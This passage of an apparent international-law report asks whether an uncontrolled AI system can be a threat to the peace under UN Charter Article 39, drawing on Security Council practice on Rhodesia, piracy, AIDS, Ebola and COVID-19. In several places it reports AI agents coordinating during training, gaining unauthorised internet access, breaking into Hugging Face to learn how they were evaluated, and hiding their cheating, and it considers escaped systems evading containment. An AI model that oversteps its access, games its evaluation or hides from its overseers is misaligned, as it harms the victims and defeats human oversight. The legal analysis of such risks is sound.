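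Even under the stricter version, the United States would have had a better excuse in June than it would now. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that proving such an incident could have been anticipated "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was talking about lawsuits against companies, but governments also know that such incidents have begun to happen.

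The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was much larger. Hugging Face's own timeline, which Stanciuc cites, counts about 17,600 actions over five days. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports how Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, described the intrusion at a discussion in Washington. According to Mehta, the agents found a way to share information and coordinate during a training run, gained unauthorised access to the internet and then targeted Hugging Face to look for information about how their performance was being evaluated.

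But it is less clear that the July intrusion crossed a border in any legally relevant way. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, and American law would ordinarily deal with one American company's software breaking into another's systems. Hugging Face has users and staff abroad, and some of the data may have been there too. Another state would still have to show that the intrusion had infringed its own rights, and having citizens who use the platform is not enough.

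American authorities did learn of this attack early. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it announced the intrusion, though it could not yet say who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed five days after the announcement that the agents were its own. The *Corfu Channel* duty requires both official knowledge of an attack and a foreign victim. Officials knew of the July attack, but it had no clear foreign victim, and there is no sign that they knew about the attack on a foreign victim in June.

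### When one state acts against another

Attribution matters most when a state wants to respond on its own authority. If Australia had sought compensation from the United States, it would have had to prove a wrongful act or omission by the United States. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty or disrupting a foreign network, that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer comply. Article 49 of the International Law Commission's Articles permits them only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. Australia could not have justified shutting down servers in California on the basis of OpenAI's conduct alone, because the shutdown would have infringed the rights of the United States.

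Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence has the same limit. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member, without specifying who must attack. In paragraph 139 of its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice described the right as applying to an armed attack "by one State against another State". It added that Israel did not attribute the attacks on it to a foreign state and that they came from territory Israel controlled. Several judges objected that Article 51 does not mention a state attacker.

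The Court was more cautious in *Armed Activities* (2005). Uganda had sent troops into the Congo and said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found that the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo, so Uganda could not rely on self-defence against that state. It left open whether international law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

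Some states have long claimed that, under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may use force against a group on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if the group has attacked it and the other state won't or can't deal with the danger. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds that states relied on the doctrine, openly or by implication, when South Africa acted in Zambia in 1980, when Turkey acted in Iraq in 1996 and when the United States killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. She warns that groups armed with AI would make the doctrine more dangerous for poor countries, which are the least able to suppress such attacks and so would lose the protection of their sovereignty most often. She would prefer to remove the word "unable" from the doctrine.

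An AI system that nobody directs would stretch the doctrine further, because even the doctrine's supporters have in mind a group that decides to attack. "Armed attack" suggests an attacker much more strongly than "threat to the peace" suggests someone making the threat. Nothing the agents did in June or July came close to an armed attack anyway.

One rule lets a state act alone even when no other state has done wrong. Article 25 of the Commission's Articles allows a plea of necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. But the act must not seriously impair another state's essential interests, so necessity could hardly excuse an attack on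 a foreign data centre.

### Why a determination is a different kind of finding

State responsibility and countermeasures require attribution because they burden a particular state. It must pay compensation or put up with an infringement of its rights, which would be unfair if it had done nothing wrong. A determination under Article 39 imposes no such burden and only allows the Security Council to choose measures. Under Article 59 of the Commission's Articles, they are without prejudice to the Charter, so one cannot use them to read a requirement of attribution into Article 39.

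The Council has acted before anyone had settled who was responsible. In 1992 it found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism was a threat to the peace, although no court had yet decided whether Libya was behind the Lockerbie bombing. But the threat was Libya's own behaviour, so the case does not show that a threat can exist without an actor.

Requiring attribution could also defeat the purpose of Article 39. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover what one of its own agents had done in Australia. If the Council had to attribute an incident before it could determine that a threat existed, a dangerous system might keep running for weeks while investigators traced it.

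Sanctions can ruin an economy, and a state that has done nothing wrong has good reason to complain if the Council imposes them on it. That is a reason not to sanction an innocent state, but it is not a reason against finding that a danger exists, or against measures that apply to all states alike. Evidence about who is behind a danger would still influence how members vote, as it should, but that doesn't make it a legal condition.

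### Is somebody's negligence always behind it?

Scholars disagree about how well the rules of attribution work for autonomous systems. Jaemin Lee has suggested that AI may exceed human control so far that it would be problematic to hold owners responsible for actions they neither knew about nor controlled. According to a reply on Verfassungsblog (2024), a public law website, direct and indirect attribution under the existing rules will be enough. The reply seems right about systems that states themselves deploy. The existing rules are clear about private systems, but under them usually no state is responsible.

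Attributing a system's act to a state doesn't always settle whether the state is responsible. The Commission does not make intention a general condition of responsibility, but a particular obligation may require it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) examines whether the ban on force requires intention. In one of his examples, a state sends a drone to kill a terrorist, but faulty facial recognition makes it kill a civilian instead. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) discusses the work of Rebecca Crootof, who has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for the harm that autonomous weapons do because no individual has the necessary intent.

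Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* goes further and claims that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Corfu Channel*, where the Court held Albania responsible for knowing about the mines and failing to act, without determining who had laid them or why.

One could also trace the harm to human conduct by arguing that a developer or deployer must always have been negligent. Most of the arguments for and against this come from the American debate about liability. At the Washington discussion that Keith describes, the former regulator Aaron Rieke argued that the law would focus on the company's conduct: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." The Medicare incident is a fairly good example, because a court might well call OpenAI's conduct careless. Information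 Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what it had done.

Such harm need not involve negligence, which means failing to take reasonable precautions. A company can take them and still be unlucky. Matthew Tokson, another American law professor, says in the same AFP report in The Straits Times that some people would ask whether a company had been negligent or whether the harm was "just sort of an unavoidable accident". Others would hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. One proposal, published on Mondaq, would do this by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. There would be little need for strict liability if negligence were always present and easy to prove.

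When a system escapes, there may be no obvious person to accuse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may go on operating after its owner has died, or that shell companies and decentralised networks may hide who controls it. Defenders of the negligence view could answer that somebody was careless to release an agent that nobody could stop, and that will often be true. But the danger may have been unknown at the time, or several people may each have made changes to an open model that were harmless alone and dangerous only in combination.

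Another question is how far back in the chain of causes responsibility can reach. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, where the connection is also direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A programmer's mistake may be a factual cause of harm without being a legal one. If such a mistake is still enough for responsibility, the claim that a human being is always responsible is true only because almost any human contribution counts.

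Even if negligence were always present, it would satisfy only the weak form of the actor requirement, since a careless company is neither a state nor an armed group. It would also be an odd thing for the Council to investigate. Diplomats would have to judge whether a company's safety tests had been reasonable, which courts can take years to decide. They would learn little about the danger to peace, because an escaped system can do the same damage whether or not its developer was careless.

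## Has the Council found a threat where no state or armed group was to blame?

The Security Council has clearly found such a threat only once, in September 2014, when it determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Nobody had started the outbreak on purpose or could order it to stop. But the Council ordered no measures based on that finding, and in 2020 it used weaker language about COVID-19, a much larger epidemic. In most of the other cases that might suggest a threat need not be someone's conduct, somebody was causing the harm, even if it wasn't a state.

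The Council seldom gives reasons for its determinations, so lawyers look closely at what it says "constitutes" the threat and whether it adds that it is "acting under Chapter VII". Since the Cold War, the Council has usually used that phrase to signal that binding decisions follow. The Charter doesn't require the phrase, and the Council has sometimes made a determination without it.

### Tankers and pirates

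In 1966 the Council found a threat to the peace in an oil delivery bound for Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence the previous November. The Council had already asked all states to stop supplying the colony with oil. In April a privately owned tanker, the *Joanna V*, reached Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique where a pipeline to Rhodesia began. Another tanker was on its way. In resolution 221 the Council determined that "the resulting situation constitutes a threat to the peace". It called on Britain to keep such ships out of Beira "by the use of force if necessary", and empowered it to arrest the *Joanna V* if the tanker unloaded its oil there.

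Resolution 221 does not mention Chapter VII. But it uses Article 39's phrase "threat to the peace", and it is hard to see what besides Chapter VII could have entitled Britain to stop foreign ships on the high seas. Delivering oil is not normally dangerous, but the Council thought it was here because the oil would help the Rhodesian government survive and the Portuguese authorities seemed willing to let it through. The "situation" therefore included an illegal government and a member state as well as the private firms shipping the oil. Resolution 221 is good evidence that private conduct can be part of a threat, but it does little to show that a threat can exist without any actor.

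Pirates are further removed from the state, because international law defines piracy as violence at sea for private ends. By 2008 they were seizing ships off Somalia, which had lacked an effective central government since 1991. The Council found in resolution 1816 that the attacks "exacerbate the situation in Somalia", and that this situation "continues to constitute a threat to international peace and security in the region". Acting under Chapter VII, it allowed states cooperating with Somalia's transitional government to enter Somali waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against the pirates.

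On this wording, the piracy made an existing threat worse but was not itself the threat. The Council called that existing threat a "situation", a word the Charter uses for matters that may have no opposing parties. But in Somalia, militias and Islamist insurgents were fighting the government and its foreign allies, and the Council had been finding a threat there since 1992. Calling the threat a situation let the Council avoid dividing the blame among all these groups, but it doesn't mean that nobody was to blame.

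The members also recorded in the resolution that the authorisation applied only to Somalia, that they had given it only after Somalia's government consented, and that nobody should treat it as establishing customary international law. Those reservations concern the right to enter another state's waters, not the finding of a threat, but they show that governments think about precedent when they vote. It may therefore matter when they leave such a clause out.

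In resolutions 1373 of 2001 and 1540 of 2004, the Council went further and found that terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction are threats in general, without tying either to a particular culprit. Resolution 1540 is hard to reconcile with the middle form of the actor requirement, because a dealer who smuggles centrifuge parts is neither a state nor an armed group. It is compatible with the weak form, since smuggling is still something that people do.

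### Dangers that are nobody's doing

On 31 January 1992, just after the Cold War ended, the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. The leaders said in a statement that the absence of war between states does not in itself ensure peace, and that "non-military sources of instability" in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields "have become threats to peace and security".

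Taken literally, this statement would defeat every form of the actor requirement, since a failed harvest or a rising sea is not somebody's conduct in the required sense. *The Ebola Pandemic as a Threat to International Peace and Security* (Diallo, 2018) argues that health crises have been threats to peace ever since, in the spirit of the Charter if not its letter. That seems to give the statement too much weight. The Council's president read it out on behalf of the members, but it was not a resolution and made no determination about any particular danger. Its next sentence also left it to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", to solve these problems. The leaders may have meant that poverty and pollution endanger peace but that somebody other than the Council should deal with them.

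In December of the same year, the Council came closer to treating suffering itself as a threat. In resolution 794, it determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" in Somalia was a threat to international peace and security, and it authorised force under Chapter VII to protect the delivery of aid. That phrase refers to the famine's toll and mentions no attacker. But the Council described the tragedy as "caused by the conflict" and made worse by obstacles to aid deliveries. The troops were there to deal with the gunmen who were creating those obstacles.

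AIDS was a clearer test, because no army was spreading the disease as a weapon. In January 2000 the Council held its first debate on a health problem, the impact of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. The disease had by then killed nearly nineteen million people worldwide. In resolution 1308 that July, the Council stressed only that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The words "if" and "may" weaken the claim, and a risk to stability is less than a threat to the peace. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and its requests mostly concerned the training and protection of peacekeepers.

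The restraint looks deliberate. Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, thinks that the Council took care not to activate Article 39. Burci and Quirin (2014), who were both lawyers at the World Health Organization (WHO), likewise write in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* that it avoided classifying AIDS as a threat. This restraint in 2000 suggests that the 1992 statement had not settled whether disease can be a threat to the peace.

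Villarreal, in *The Security Council and COVID-19*, sorts the resolutions on disease into two groups. Some treat an outbreak as a complication of an existing conflict, which he calls "diseases within security". Others treat an outbreak as a threat in itself because it can destabilise countries, which he calls "securitized diseases". Resolution 1308 mostly belongs in the first group, because it stresses that violence helps the virus to spread and that the virus endangers peacekeepers. Only the hypothetical "if unchecked" suggests that a disease could be a threat in its own right.

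In 2004, a panel appointed by the Secretary-General went further than the Council and defined a threat to international security as "any event or process" that causes death on a large scale and undermines states. This definition does not require an actor, and the panel listed infectious disease among its examples. According to Burci and Quirin, the panel envisaged the Council working with the WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII. The following year, the Secretary-General said he was ready to use Article 99 to bring an overwhelming outbreak to the Council's attention. But at the 2005 UN summit, world leaders only called for full implementation of the WHO's revised health rules.

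### What the Council found about Ebola

Ebola is a virus that spreads through contact with sick people's body fluids and kills a large share of those who catch it. Guinea reported an outbreak to the WHO in March 2014, and it soon spread to neighbouring Liberia and Sierra Leone. In August the WHO declared an international public health emergency. At the end of that month, the presidents of the three countries wrote to the Secretary-General to ask for a coordinated international response. On 15 September, in a resolution about its peacekeepers in Liberia, the Council expressed grave concern about Ebola but did not call it a threat to the peace.

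Three days later it did. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), a record of the meeting, says that before the debate Margaret Chan, the head of the WHO, cited reports of more than 5,500 infections and far more than 2,500 deaths, which she called vast underestimates. The number of cases was doubling every three weeks. David Nabarro, who was coordinating the UN's work on Ebola, estimated that the response would have to be twenty times greater to get ahead of the disease. A health worker in Liberia's capital told the Council by video that people turned away from his clinic were dying at its front door. By mid-January 2015 the WHO had recorded 21,724 cases and 8,641 deaths.

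In resolution 2177, adopted unanimously, the Council recognised that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the three countries. It added that, unless contained, the outbreak might lead to "further instances of civil unrest, social tensions" and a worse political and security climate. It then determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was "a threat to international peace and security".

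No one was blamed for the outbreak in the resolution or at the meeting. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council, "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries." The members praised the affected governments for their commitments to fight the disease and acknowledged that the outbreak might be more than those governments could manage.

The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the text, the most in the Council's history. The published draft (UN Security Council, 2014) lists slightly more, including China, Russia and Colombia. Colombia's representative nevertheless told the meeting that the situation "cannot be characterized as a threat to international peace and security in general". He accepted that the outbreak could erode stability in some of the countries, but he thought it was not strictly a security matter and wanted the General Assembly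 to decide who was competent to deal with it. Wilson points out that the overwhelming majority of other speakers did not share his doubt.

The Council encouraged the three governments to set up quick diagnosis, isolation and treatment. It called on other states to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff, and to lift travel and border restrictions, which were hurting the affected economies and keeping medical help out. It urged states to follow the WHO's non-binding recommendations, and even called on airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open.

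All of these are requests. The only thing the Council "decides" in the resolution's thirteen operative paragraphs is to "remain seized of the matter", meaning to keep it on the agenda. The resolution does not mention Chapter VII or any article of the Charter. The UN's emergency health mission to West Africa did not depend on the determination. The Secretary-General announced it on his own authority, and the General Assembly backed it the next day.

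### Weaker words for Congo and COVID-19

The Council had a chance to repeat its finding in 2018, when Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Armed groups there were attacking the people trying to contain it. In resolution 2439, the Council condemned the attacks, demanded safe access for medical staff, and expressed concern that the fighting was hampering their work and helping the virus to spread. It did not find that the outbreak was a threat to the peace or invoke Chapter VII.

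The differences between the two outbreaks can explain this. In West Africa the disease endangered a peace that had lasted about a decade, whereas in Congo a war was already under way and made the disease harder to stop. The Congolese outbreak was also still small, at a few hundred cases. When the Council next renewed its peacekeeping mission in Congo, in resolution 2463 of March 2019, it acted under Chapter VII. But on Villarreal's account, Ebola was by then one element of a threat that already existed, and the binding measure he mentions, an arms embargo, was aimed at armed groups.

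By 1 July 2020, when the Council adopted resolution 2532 on COVID-19, the pandemic had reached almost every country, with more than ten million known cases and about half a million deaths. The Council reused the phrase "unprecedented extent" from its 2014 Ebola resolution but changed the rest of the sentence. Instead of "determining" that the outbreak constituted a threat, as it had in 2014, it was "considering" that the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security".

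That expression comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, where Article 33 uses it for disputes that the parties should try to resolve and Article 34 for what the Council may investigate. Anyone drafting a Council resolution would know this, and would know that the phrase does not allow the Council to impose sanctions or authorize force. The Council demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least ninety days, with an exception for operations against certain terrorist groups. Those demands were addressed to the people fighting, who could comply. Villarreal notes that it remained unclear what should happen if they didn't.

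The members probably chose weaker words because of a political quarrel, not because they had come to doubt that a disease can be a threat to the peace. The United States was accusing both China and the WHO over the pandemic, and this affected the negotiations. Negri, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, describes the final text as a compromise in neutral language, from which the members had dropped all the controversial references. Ilja Richard Pavone, in ESIL Reflections' *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, regards the resolution as a step back from the Ebola resolution.

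The Council used its strongest wording for Ebola, which killed the fewest people, and its weakest for AIDS, which killed the most. Unlike with the other two, no powerful state stood to lose anything if the Council found Ebola to be a threat. The affected governments had asked for help, and no permanent member was accusing another of having caused the outbreak. A powerful state's opposition has also mattered on climate change, which the Council has never agreed is a threat. In 2020, the International Crisis Group reports, Germany gave up proposals for a resolution after the United States promised a veto. A permanent member can use its veto for reasons that have nothing to do with law, so the Council's failure to find a threat is weak evidence about what Article 39 allows.

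### Was the threat the disease or the unrest it might cause?

The Ebola finding has divided lawyers. Anna Hood raised the problem in the title of her 2015 article, *Ebola: A Threat to the Parameters of a Threat to the Peace?* If the virus itself was the threat, the Council had found a threat with no human conduct behind it. But the threat may have been the riots and renewed fighting that the virus could cause, in which case the resolution would fit the Council's older practice on civil wars.

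Wilson leans towards locating the threat in the outbreak's consequences. He writes that it came from several effects together, such as economic decline, food shortages, the spread of the disease to other countries and the danger to peacebuilding, rather than simply from the outbreak or the deaths alone. He stresses that Liberia and Sierra Leone had only recently come out of long civil wars. Diallo gives this setting even more weight, arguing that a health crisis in these countries could become a threat to peace because they were still trying to restore lasting peace.

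Much of the debate in the Council supports them. France's ambassador called Ebola a threat particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict. Rwanda's ambassador said that the fragile gains of peacekeeping justified the Council's involvement. At a later meeting, Russia's representative warned that the epidemic could reignite dormant conflicts. Chile's representative was speaking of regions that were building peace with the help of UN missions when he referred to threats "of any type or origin", although the phrase alone sounds like a rejection of any actor requirement.

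The text of the resolution supports the opposite reading. One paragraph mentions possible unrest, but the next calls the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" a threat, rather than the instability resulting from it. Burci and Quirin accordingly describe this as the first time that the Council had considered a disease outbreak "as such" to be a threat. Some speakers also described the disease itself as a threat. Lithuania's ambassador, for instance, called it an unconventional threat that could be as devastating as any conflict if left unchecked.

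Pavone takes a similar view in *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016). He considers it new that the Council treated a wholly natural event as destabilising and therefore dangerous to peace. He adds that the discussion would have been quite different if somebody had spread the virus deliberately, because the Council would then have been dealing with a biological attack.

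The most natural reading draws on both views, treating the outbreak as the source of the danger and unrest as one way the outbreak could damage the peace. This reading also explains why the Council referred to the outbreak's "extent". Ebola had been known since 1976, and the Council had taken no notice of it before. A few dozen cases in a village would not have brought down a government, but that might have happened with several thousand cases, doubling every three weeks in countries with hardly any doctors.

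It makes little difference to the actor requirement who is right. Even if the threat was the unrest, most of it had not yet happened in September 2014. The Council did not accuse any group of planning it, and the people who might have taken part were mainly frightened or hungry. A defender of the weak form of the requirement could reply that their violence would still have been human conduct. But on that argument a drought in a fragile country would also qualify, because desperate people may fight over food, and so would an earthquake that led to looting. If it is enough that people might react violently to a natural disaster, the weak form no longer excludes anything, and the only test left is whether a danger could lead to fighting.

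Blaming the epidemic on human failures does not save the weak form either. Failing to stop a virus is different from being the danger oneself, and the Council did not find that anybody's failure was the threat. There were failures, though, and they may explain why the epidemic got so bad. In Opinio Juris' *Ebola will be a Chapter VII issue*, the American law professor Jens David Ohlin blamed the three governments for not taking the measures needed to find and isolate patients. The WHO was slow to raise the alarm, and Argentina's representative told the Council that the crisis resulted from severe global inequality.

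### Does a finding without orders count?

A more serious objection is that the determination had no legal consequences. Burci and Quirin think its wording "points to" Chapter VII, but they note that the determination appears only in the preamble and that no enforcement followed. They also see a difficulty in using Chapter VII for any health emergency, because enforcement against an epidemic has no particular target. Pavone wrote on Völkerrechtsblog that the resolution was not as revolutionary as many scholars believed, because the Council had only made recommendations.

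The finding's place in the preamble proves very little, because the Council usually puts its determinations there. Its findings on piracy in 2008 and terrorism in 2001 are also in preambles, and nobody doubts that they were made under Article 39. The missing reference to Chapter VII is more of a problem, but the 1966 tanker resolution also lacks one, and that resolution authorised force.

A determination is complete without binding orders, because Article 39 lets the Council stop at recommendations. Pavone suggests that the Ebola recommendations were provisional measures under Article 40, but this seems mistaken, because an epidemic has no "parties concerned". They fit much better under Article 39's provision for recommendations.

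Binding measures were also conceivable. Wilson can imagine the Council imposing travel restrictions to stop a disease from spreading, although he considers sanctions largely irrelevant to the causes of an epidemic. The Council might have ordered states to reopen their borders to medical flights, instead of only asking them to. It probably gave no orders for practical reasons. Governments were promising help, and an order would have caused resentment without bringing in more nurses.

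Commentators have disagreed about what sort of finding the Council made on Ebola in resolution 2177. Murphy calls it the declaration of an Article 39 threat, which activated the Council's most powerful tool under the Charter. *The Human Security Dimensions of Ebola* also places it under Chapter VII. But about a month after the vote, Ohlin wrote on Opinio Juris that Ebola "may become" a threat to international peace and security. Once that happened, he argued, the Council could authorise intervention without the consent of the affected states. He may have overlooked the resolution. Even so, the fact that a specialist could discuss the legal consequences of such a finding as if they still lay in the future suggests how quietly the Council had acted.

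Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, distinguishes a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 from a threat or endangerment to "international peace and security", the wider phrase in Article 24(1), which gives the Council its general responsibility. She argues that the Council's mandate to deal with pandemics and similar dangers rests mainly on Article 24(1). The International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia gives this view some support. The Court held that Article 24 gives the Council general powers beyond those in the specific chapters, and that the Council's decisions can bind members even outside Chapter VII, though some governments have disputed this.

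Her distinction fits the COVID-19 resolution, because "likely to endanger" is not the language of Article 39. The wording of the 2014 Ebola resolution does not support extending the distinction to it. There the Council used the verb "determining", which comes from Article 39, and the phrase "threat to international peace and security", which it also used when it imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 and authorised force against pirates in 2008. One would have to explain why the same words are a determination under Article 39 in those resolutions but not in this one. If the distinction did cover the Ebola resolution, that resolution would not be evidence on whether Article 39 requires an actor.

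The Ebola finding is still a weaker precedent than a binding resolution would be. More than 130 states co-sponsored the Ebola resolution, which does look like the general acceptance that the judges in the Tadić appeal relied on. But the text obliged nobody to do anything and concerned countries that had asked for help, and governments will often agree to a symbolic text when they would resist a binding one. Pavone later judged in ESIL Reflections that the Council's role was crucial in raising money and coordinating the effort, but ultimately symbolic because it issued no measures under Articles 41 or 42.

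### What is left of the requirement

This record is inconsistent with the strict form of the actor requirement. The Council has found threats in terrorism and in the spread of weapons to private hands, and those resolutions cannot be read as treating every terrorist or smuggler as a state agent. Nor has the Council made a state's weakness or tolerance a condition for finding a threat, although one could say that it is often part of the background, as Portugal's was in 1966.

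The middle form does slightly better, since militias, insurgents or terrorist organisations were involved in many of the situations that the Council has called threats. But the Council has never suggested that their involvement made those situations threats, and the smuggler in resolution 1540 need not belong to any armed group. The middle form describes the Council's usual cases fairly well, but it is not a rule that the Council follows.

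Only the weak form is still arguable, and resolution 2177 is the one clear finding against it. Its defenders must either read "outbreak" to mean "unrest", which does not help them, or deny that the Council was using Article 39. Neither argument is convincing. They could more easily defend the narrower claim that the Council may impose binding measures only when some human being's conduct is the threat. None of the resolutions on disease contradicts this. Whenever the Council ordered something binding in these cases, gunmen, smugglers or an illegal government were involved.

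The narrower claim is probably wrong as a matter of law, because Article 39 sets the same threshold for recommendations and orders. If the Ebola outbreak was enough of a threat to justify thirteen paragraphs of advice, it was also enough to justify an order. But a government resisting such an order could fairly answer that it had supported the Ebola resolution because it was not binding.

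## Does an AI system that nobody directs fit the category?

An AI system that nobody directs can probably be a threat to the peace if it does grave damage in several countries or could lead states to fight each other. None of the publicly known incidents of 2026 came close to either. The Security Council seems never to have found a threat of this kind, so any argument has to start from the threats it has found. Four arguments compare such a system with a virus, an accident that starts a war, a government's failure to control what happens on its territory, or an armed group. These arguments are this report's own, based on the Charter and the Council's practice, and are not established doctrine.

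### A hazard like a virus

In 2014 the Council found that the extent of an Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace, though nobody had started the outbreak on purpose and nobody could order it to stop. An escaped AI system that copies itself from computer to computer would be similar in both respects. The test would be how far it had spread, how much harm it was doing and whether governments could contain it. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the United Nations panel on AI, described the danger similarly when he briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, calling it a threat "that none can contain alone, and that does not respect the borders we defend", as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

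The comparison with Ebola has an obvious weakness, because somebody trained the AI system and chose to run it, probably for profit. A virus that escapes from a laboratory would be a better comparison, because there too people create the danger without wanting the harm. The Council has never ruled on such a case. But a laboratory origin would not make an epidemic less deadly, and nothing in the Ebola resolution depended on where the virus came from. The developer's role matters for deciding who should pay for the damage and who can help to stop it, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

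Nuclear accidents are a more awkward precedent. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. People had built the reactor, but nobody wanted the explosion, and the fallout reached much of Europe. The Council made no determination under Article 39. Within months, states negotiated two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early notification of accidents and one on mutual assistance. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any resolution, so the Council's inaction is weak evidence about what Article 39 allows. But the treaties do suggest that governments prefer to take technological accidents to a technical body. At the September briefing, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI today with the beginning of the atomic age and concluded that states should regulate it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار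 وجودية»*.

An AI system may also find out about efforts to contain it and plan around them. Viruses mutate, but they can't do that. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. If an escaped system could conceal copies of itself, nobody could count infected machines the way the World Health Organization counted Ebola patients, and the Council would have to judge how far the system had spread largely by its effects.

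All of this applies best to an escaped system. A hosted system is a poor fit because its developer can turn off the machines, which will usually stop the harm before the Council could meet. An exception might be a system that did enormous damage in the first few hours and whose developer refused to turn it off, but the refusal would be somebody's conduct. The comparison with Ebola offers very little support for treating a class of systems that might one day escape as a threat. The Council waited until thousands of people had caught the disease, and it has never found that the existence of dangerous viruses is itself a threat.

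### A war by mistake

*AI leaders to brief UN*, in The Straits Times, quotes a European diplomat who, speaking anonymously before the September briefing, thought the key question was whether we might one day see "algorithms interacting with each other trigger a war". The diplomat was not interpreting Article 39, but one can adapt the remark into a test for it. The test would be whether what the system does could lead fairly directly to fighting between states or within one.

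Such a war could start if an AI system damaged something of military importance, such as a power grid or a communications satellite, and investigators traced the intrusion to computers in a rival country. The system might simply have broken into those computers first, but the rival would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty. The injured government would then have to decide with little evidence whether it was under attack. Tracing an AI agent's actions can take weeks, as it did in the Australian case, while a government that thinks its defences are failing may believe it has only hours.

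Machines have come close to causing a war before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The United States had done nothing that night, yet the two countries may have been in greater danger than in many situations that the Council has called threats. AI could also affect decisions to go to war more directly, and *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller 2026) introduces a collection of research on governments' use of AI in such decisions. If a government used such a system to interpret damage caused by another machine's mistake, a second mistake could make the situation worse.

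This argument requires much less of the Council than the comparison with a virus, because it is close to the older practice on civil wars. Even people who think that a state must be behind every threat could accept the result once a government started to mobilise, because the mobilisation would be that government's conduct. But they would have to say that there was no threat until then. That would be a strange rule, since the Council could do the most good before either government mobilised, by telling both that neither had attacked the other, though they might not believe it.

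The argument fails when everyone knows what happened. Once OpenAI admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody could blame a foreign government. If a system killed thousands of people in two friendly countries and its developer admitted everything, there might be no risk of war. Few people would say that the deaths were therefore outside the Council's responsibility, so the risk of war can't be the only test.

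The same intrusion could therefore be a threat in one place and not in another. An accident that Australia would raise with the United States by telephone might bring India and Pakistan close to war. Article 39 is about danger to peace, and that danger depends on which states are involved.

A hosted system would be a threat on this view only if its developer were slow to admit responsibility or if other governments didn't believe the explanation. They might well doubt it if the developer worked closely with its country's armed forces. The risk is greater with an escaped system, because there may be nobody who can explain what it is doing. For a class of systems, the Council would have to rely on a forecast that one of them will escape and that a government will then misread what it does. Precautions against such mistakes don't depend on a determination by the Council, and some governments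 already take them. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" reached in September. Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in November for direct lines of communication between states to prevent miscalculation.

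### A failure to control it

The Council has several times found a threat in a government's failure to act. In 1992 the threat was Libya's failure to renounce terrorism. In 1996 it was Sudan's failure to comply with requests that included handing over suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president (resolution 1054). In 1999 it was the failure of the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, to meet demands that included no longer sheltering terrorists (resolution 1267). By analogy, the Council could find a threat in a government's failure to control AI developers on its territory, or in a company's failure to control its own systems. The AI system itself would only be evidence of that failure.

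Much of what the speakers said in September fits this description. Bengio denied that the companies are trapped in a race with each other, and called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). One could judge a company's failure by that standard, but it is Altman's own, and no government has to enforce it.

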